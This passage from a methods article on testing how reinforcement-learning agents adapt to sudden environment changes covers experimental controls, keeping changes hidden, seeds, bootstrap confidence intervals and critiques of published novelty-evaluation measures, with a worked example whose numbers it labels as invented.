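The jam and the switch should look identical to the agent until its second attempt. The tester therefore uses the same grid layouts and random numbers in both conditions and makes the first failure happen in the same episode. Any difference in behaviour then comes from what the agent observed after that failure. The tester can use the same runs to test the switch and the reversal. After 200 episodes with the blue key, the tester saves the agent, lets one copy continue and gives another copy a lock that takes the yellow key.

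Half of the agents should learn with the blue key first, in case one colour is easier to see or reach. These agents also serve as the comparison group for the reversal, so no separate group is needed. When their lock switches to yellow, they have to adopt a key they have never used, while the agents in the reversal only have to return to a key they used before.

An agent that ignored the switch does perfectly after the reversal because it never stopped fetching the yellow key, so the tester has to check that the agent was using the blue key just before the reversal. An agent can also pass the repainted-room test without any skill if its input doesn't record wall colour, which may be the case for agents like WorldCloner that receive a list of objects and their properties.

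### Controls

| Control | What the tester does | What the comparison isolates |
|---|---|---|
| No change | Lets the agent continue in the original grid | Ordinary variation, false alarms and improvement that would have happened anyway |
| Frozen agent | Turns learning off and clears the agent's memory before each attempt | How much of the score comes from adaptation and how much from a routine that still works |
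| Agent trained from scratch | Starts a newcomer in the changed grid at the moment of the change | Whether earlier knowledge helps or gets in the way |
| Disclosed change | Tells the agent about the change when it happens | How much the agent loses by having to notice the change |
| Agent trained directly in the new environment | Trains a newcomer there until it stops improving | The level that this kind of agent can reach |

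The same run can supply both newcomers. Its early episodes show how fast an agent learns without earlier knowledge, and its final performance shows what is achievable. Without that final figure, a tester can't tell whether an agent that stops improving at 80% has adapted badly or has reached the limit of a harder grid.

The test in which the agent is told about the change needs the most care. Gamage and colleagues' Angry Birds tests include an informed setting, where the agent is told when the change occurs, and an uninformed one. But they ran their learning agents only in the informed setting and their rule-based agents only in the uninformed one, so the results can't show how much having to detect the change lowered any single agent's performance. A fair comparison requires running the same agent in both settings.

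Telling an agent when the lock changed also differs from telling it what changed, which is what Singh and colleagues told their terminal agents. A grid agent can't read a message, so the tester has to trigger whatever the agent's own detector would trigger. For WorldCloner, this means switching its learning back on. A plain PPO agent has no such mechanism, so telling it about the change can't help, and getting the same result with and without telling it wouldn't show how well it detects changes.

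### Keeping the change secret

Neither the agent nor its developer should know that a change is coming, because the developer could build in the answer. In *Introduction to open-world AI*, Holder, Langley and colleagues (2025) point out that the same people have often designed both the agent and its test, in which case the change isn't truly unanticipated. DARPA's SAIL-ON programme had ten teams design agents and six other teams evaluate them. It also required each agent to work in several domains, which made it harder to succeed by guessing what one set of evaluators would do.

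This secrecy makes the results hard for peer reviewers to verify, as Holder and colleagues acknowledge. The evaluators could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of their code before the test and the code itself afterwards, so that anyone can confirm they didn't alter the environment changes after seeing the agents.

An agent can also predict the change from its timing. If the switch is equally likely to come at any episode from 101 to 300, an agent that reaches episode 300 without one can be certain that it is due. If the switch instead has a 1-in-200 chance of happening at each episode, waiting doesn't help the agent predict it. About 13% of trials would then pass 400 episodes without a switch, and these can serve as no-change runs. After a switch, the tester should run the same number of episodes in every trial, so that all agents have equal time to recover.

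Developers still need some changes to practise on. Evaluators could give them grids in which the goal moves or the door starts to need two keys, and hold back the key swap. Holding back only the colours would be a weaker test, because an agent that has practised switching from yellow to blue has little left to discover when the lock switches from red to green.

Balloch tuned exploration methods in two acceptable ways in his thesis. For the grid worlds, he tuned each method's settings on the door-and-key grid with no change in it. For the walking robot, he tuned them on a different task, in which a cart balances a pole and the pole's length changes. He then tested them on a robot whose thighs grew longer.

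### Choosing changes that agents can solve

The key swap is only one type of change, a delta, so the permanent-switch condition should be repeated with a barrier and a shortcut. Using equal numbers of all three stops any one type from dominating the results, but the tester should still report them separately. *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* leaves out changes that make a mission easier, so a test built that way can't penalise an agent for failing to look for better routes.

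A computer search can check each grid's label and whether the grid can be solved. Breadth-first search examines every situation the agent can reach in one action, then in two, and so on, until it reaches the goal or runs out of new situations. Running it under the old and new rules gives the shortest solution before and after the change. Comparing the two lengths shows whether the change is a barrier, a delta or a shortcut in that grid. If the search finds no solution under the new rules, the tester discards the grid. The shortest solution must also fit within the episode's step limit, with enough steps left to try the wrong key first.

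Angry Birds levels are harder to search exhaustively, so Gamage and colleagues made theirs solvable by construction. For each type of level, designers specified which objects the bird had to be able to reach and where other objects could go, and a generator produced 350 variations within those limits.

A solvable grid may still be too hard to learn in the time available. The results of the agent trained directly in the new environment will show whether it is. Difficulty labels are a poor substitute for this check. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues' Monopoly agent won more often after changes labelled as harder: it won 75% of its games after "easy" changes to the positions and colour sets of properties, 78% after "medium" ones and 82% after "hard" ones.

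### A hypothetical comparison of two agents

All the numbers in this example are invented. In each episode, an agent has time to fetch one key and try it once. The quick agent revises its policy heavily after every surprise, while the slow agent changes its policy only a little at a time. Both open the door in every episode when nothing changes, and both use the blue key every time by the time of the reversal. The frozen agent is a copy of the slow agent with learning turned off.

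| Condition | Successes in 50 episodes: quick | Slow | Frozen | Primary measure: quick | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single jam | 35 | 49 | 49 | 14 needless episodes | 0 |
| Permanent switch | 45 | 25 | 0 | 90% success | 50% |
| Reversal | 45 | 35 | 50 | 0 more than an agent new to the yellow key | 10 more |
| Repainted room | 32 | 48 | 48 | 18 successes lost | 2 |
| New building | 43 | 43 | 28 | 2 more than a newcomer | 10 more |
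| Average success | 80% | 80% | 70% | | |

The quick and slow agents have the same average, although the quick agent wastes 14 episodes after a jam and the slow agent fails 25 times after a switch. The frozen agent averages 70% without learning, because its old routine is right in three of the five conditions. The average also depends on which conditions the tester includes. Without the repainted room, the quick agent averages 84% and the slow agent 76%.

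The success counts from the reversal are also misleading without the primary measures. The quick agent succeeds 45 times and the slow one 35, but an agent that has never used the yellow key would also succeed 45 times. The quick agent has therefore shown no benefit from its earlier experience and may have relearned how to use the yellow key. The slow agent does better than its own comparison, which suggests that it kept some of its old skill.

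To choose between them, a designer needs to know how often jams and lasting changes occur. A jam costs the quick agent 15 episodes, including the jam itself, and costs the slow agent one. A switch costs them 5 and 25. With J jams and C switches, the quick agent loses fewer episodes if

15J + 5C < J + 25C

or when there are fewer than about 1.4 jams per switch. The first lock in the earlier Bayesian example jammed on 2% of attempts and had a 1% chance of changing, so it had about two jams per change. The slow agent would be the better choice there.

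False alarms may cost more than lost time. Suppose that whenever the quick agent mistakes a jam for a change, the owner calls a locksmith, at a cost equal to 26 lost episodes. Each jam then costs the quick agent 41 episodes, and it is the better choice only if there is less than one jam for every two switches. (Both agents call the locksmith after a real switch, so that cost doesn't affect the comparison.)

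A better-informed agent could outperform both of these. If it knew this lock's jam rate and knew that the blue key was the alternative, it could change keys after two failures in a row. It would then succeed 49 times out of 50 after a jam and 48 times out of 50 after a switch, beating both agents after a switch and at least matching them after a jam. The test should therefore report the two scores side by side, so that readers can see when an agent does well on both.

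### Common errors

Tests often signal the change to the agent by accident. NovGrid avoids this by swapping the grid at an ordinary episode reset, which happens at the start of every episode. But a tester who stops the program and loads the changed grid separately may also restart the learning-rate schedule or empty the store of past experience, and either could help the agent relearn. A task label that changes from 1 to 2 also signals the change.

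In *NovelGym* (Goel, Wei and colleagues, 2024), the input itself can reveal a change in the test environment, a Minecraft-like grid where the agent gathers materials to craft a pogo stick. Their agent's main sensor has eight readings for every type of object, so a new type makes the input longer. When they added a chest, a new "approach" action also appeared in the agent's list. This suits their purpose, since an agent can't use an object it can't perceive, but it makes the test unsuitable for measuring how well an agent detects changes. Including unused slots for objects and actions from the start would avoid the problem.

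Leaving out runs that failed to recover favours agents that recover quickly or not at all, as RE3 did in Balloch's lava maze. The tester should report the share of runs that recovered and record the recovery time of the others as the full length of the trial. For those runs, the recorded time is only a lower limit, because how much longer they needed is unknown. If more than half of the runs recovered, the median recovery time doesn't depend on these unknown times, so it is safer to use than the mean.

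A recovery time means little without the size of the initial drop in performance. Goel and colleagues report both, averaged over ten runs. They compared RAPid-Learn, the hybrid of planning and learning described earlier, with a PPO agent that carried over its trained network.

| Change | Hybrid: drop in success | Hybrid: steps to adapt | PPO: drop in success | PPO: steps to adapt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
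| A fence surrounds the trees | 41 points | 66,400 | 100 points | 701,760 |
| The crafting table is on fire | 100 points | 252,000 | 100 points | 127,200 |
| A chest supplies every ingredient | Not recorded | Not recorded | 1 point | 24,000 |

After the fence appeared, the hybrid agent lost much less performance than PPO, which the recovery times alone wouldn't show. After the fire, both agents started from zero and PPO adapted about twice as fast, although the paper's text says hybrid agents adapted faster after every change. The 24,000 steps for the chest are a fixed training period, not a recovery time, because PPO's success barely fell.

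Blank cells also leave missed opportunities out of the results, when these should count against the agent. The hybrid agent ignored the chest because none of its steps failed, and Goel and colleagues treat the chest as no novelty for that agent. PPO may have missed most of the opportunity too. The chest lets an agent skip most of the task, yet PPO's average solution time changed by only about 3.5, compared with 63 to 103 for the harmful changes. For shortcuts, the tester should compare the agent's solution time with that of the shortest solution the search found.

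A composite score can hide which ability an agent has. *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* gives an aircraft a score of 1 for destroying its target without friendly casualties, 0.5 for safely aborting and 0 for failing. It treats a 1 as evidence that the agent detected and correctly characterised the change, and a 0.5 as evidence that it at least detected it. An agent that aborts every mission would get credit for detection each time. An agent whose usual route happens to avoid the longer-range missiles would get full marks without noticing them.

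Developers can also tune an agent to the test changes by running the test repeatedly. If they run the key swap, adjust the exploration rate and run the swap again, the final score partly reflects tuning to that swap. They can do this even with a hidden change if the evaluators return a score after every attempt. To reduce this problem, the evaluators can limit the number of attempts or reserve a set of changes for a single final run.

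Finally, agents must not carry lessons from one trial into the next. In *Measuring the Performance of Open-World AI Systems*, Pinto, Renz and colleagues (2022) let an agent learn throughout a trial but return it to its initial state before the next. Otherwise, the second trial with a blue key would test the agent's memory of the first.

### Seeds, confidence intervals and interquartile means

A seed is the number that starts a program's random number generator. It can determine the network's initial weights, the grid layouts and the agent's random choices, so two runs that differ only in their seeds can end very differently. The tester should train a separate agent for each seed. Fifty episodes from each of eight agents aren't 400 independent results, because all the episodes from one agent depend on how its training went.

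Suppose an agent is run eight times and succeeds in 0, 6, 40, 42, 43, 44, 46 and 47 of the 50 episodes after the switch. The mean is 33.5, which is not close to any run's result. The interquartile mean leaves out the lowest and highest quarters of the runs and averages the rest. Here the remaining runs are 40, 42, 43 and 44, which average 42.25.

The interquartile mean describes a typical run and changes less than the ordinary mean when one run is extreme. But in this example it discards both runs in which the agent largely failed. An agent that fails in a quarter of its runs can get the same interquartile mean as one that never fails. A tester who uses it should also report the share of runs in which the agent recovered, or plot every run.

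A confidence interval shows how precisely the runs determine an average. The bootstrap is a common way to calculate one:

1. Draw eight results at random from the eight runs, allowing repeats.
2. Calculate the average of those eight.
3. Repeat this thousands of times.
4. Report the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages.

For the mean in this example, the interval runs from roughly 20 to 44, which is too wide to tell whether the agent is better or worse than one with a mean of 30. The width shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so halving it takes about four times as many. The same steps work for the interquartile mean. Balloch plots interquartile means for the key swap, and elsewhere in his thesis gives 95% bootstrap intervals from five seeds, which are too few to make such intervals reliable.

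A standard deviation describes how much individual runs vary and, unlike a confidence interval, doesn't shrink as the number of runs grows. In one of Goel and colleagues' tests, the agent had to stand further from a trader before it could trade. PPO took an average of 350,880 steps to adapt, with a standard deviation of 237,039, and PPO with a curiosity bonus took 227,040, with a standard deviation of 112,120. PPO with the bonus averaged about 124,000 fewer steps, but with ten runs each, an approximate 95% confidence interval for the reduction is −40,000 to 290,000 steps, so the bonus may have made no difference.

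Comparing two agents on the same layouts, with the lock changing in the same episode, can narrow this interval. The tester calculates the difference between the agents on each layout, then an interval for the average difference. The tester should also choose the primary measures beforehand, because with five conditions and several measures for each, one agent is likely to look better on some measure by chance.

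### How published guidance differs

The usual protocol in open-world learning, which SAIL-ON used, corresponds only to the permanent switch. The main detection measures Pinto and colleagues propose for it assume the agent knows there will be only one change. The protocol excludes jams and reversals, so it can't test whether an agent that adapts quickly also overreacts to accidents.

Gamage and colleagues also go beyond the five conditions by combining eight changes with five physical scenarios, such as rolling and sliding, for a total of 40 combinations. This tests whether an agent can handle reversed gravity in general or only in one kind of level. A similar test in the grid would put the new lock in several layouts and in tasks with other goals. Their "area under the success curve" is the average success over all the tasks after the change, which is also the primary measure for the permanent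 switch.

SAIL-ON compared each agent with a standard agent that had no mechanism for handling change. The resulting scores are easy to misread because two formulas share the name "novelty reaction performance". Holder and colleagues use the ratio already described, in which 1 means that the agent performs as well after the change as the standard agent did before it. Pinto and colleagues divide the agent's performance after the change by the sum of that performance and the standard agent's performance before the change, so equal performance gives 0.5. In the hypothetical switch, if the standard agent always succeeded before the change, the slow agent scores 0.5 on the first formula and 0.33 on the second.

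Another SAIL-ON measure, performance task improvement, compares the agents after the change:

agent's performance / (agent's performance + standard agent's performance)

This fails when the standard agent scores zero, as the frozen agent does after the key swap. The quick and slow agents would both score 1, and so would an agent that opened the door once in 50 episodes. The separate controls avoid this by reporting the actual success rates. SAIL-ON also calculated its measures for the first and last 10% of the tasks after the change, which distinguishes early losses from incomplete recovery.

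Holder and colleagues report that agents' performance after a change didn't depend directly on how accurately they detected it, and that being able to describe the change didn't greatly improve adaptation. They add that some agents lost little performance because their approach never relied on the details that changed. The frozen control identifies such cases. These lessons support measuring detection separately from recovery, although the article only summarises the programme's results.

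Kejriwal and colleagues argue that a fully developed open-world learner should be "antifragile", meaning that it recovers quickly from adverse events and gets better at handling them. Neither the five conditions nor the usual protocol can test this, because both return the agent to its initial state between trials. A test of antifragility would expose each agent to a series of different changes without a reset and measure whether it recovers faster from the tenth than from the first. The order has to vary between agents, in case the later changes are easier. The tester should also try each change on a separate fresh copy of the agent. If the experienced agent recovers more slowly than the copy, the cause may be a loss of plasticity like the one Dohare and colleagues found.

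*Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, which offers guidance for language-model agents, uses "open-world" for tests on long, messy real-world tasks, such as building and shipping a product. An agent can do well on such a task even if its environment never changes, so these tests don't necessarily measure adaptation to sudden change.
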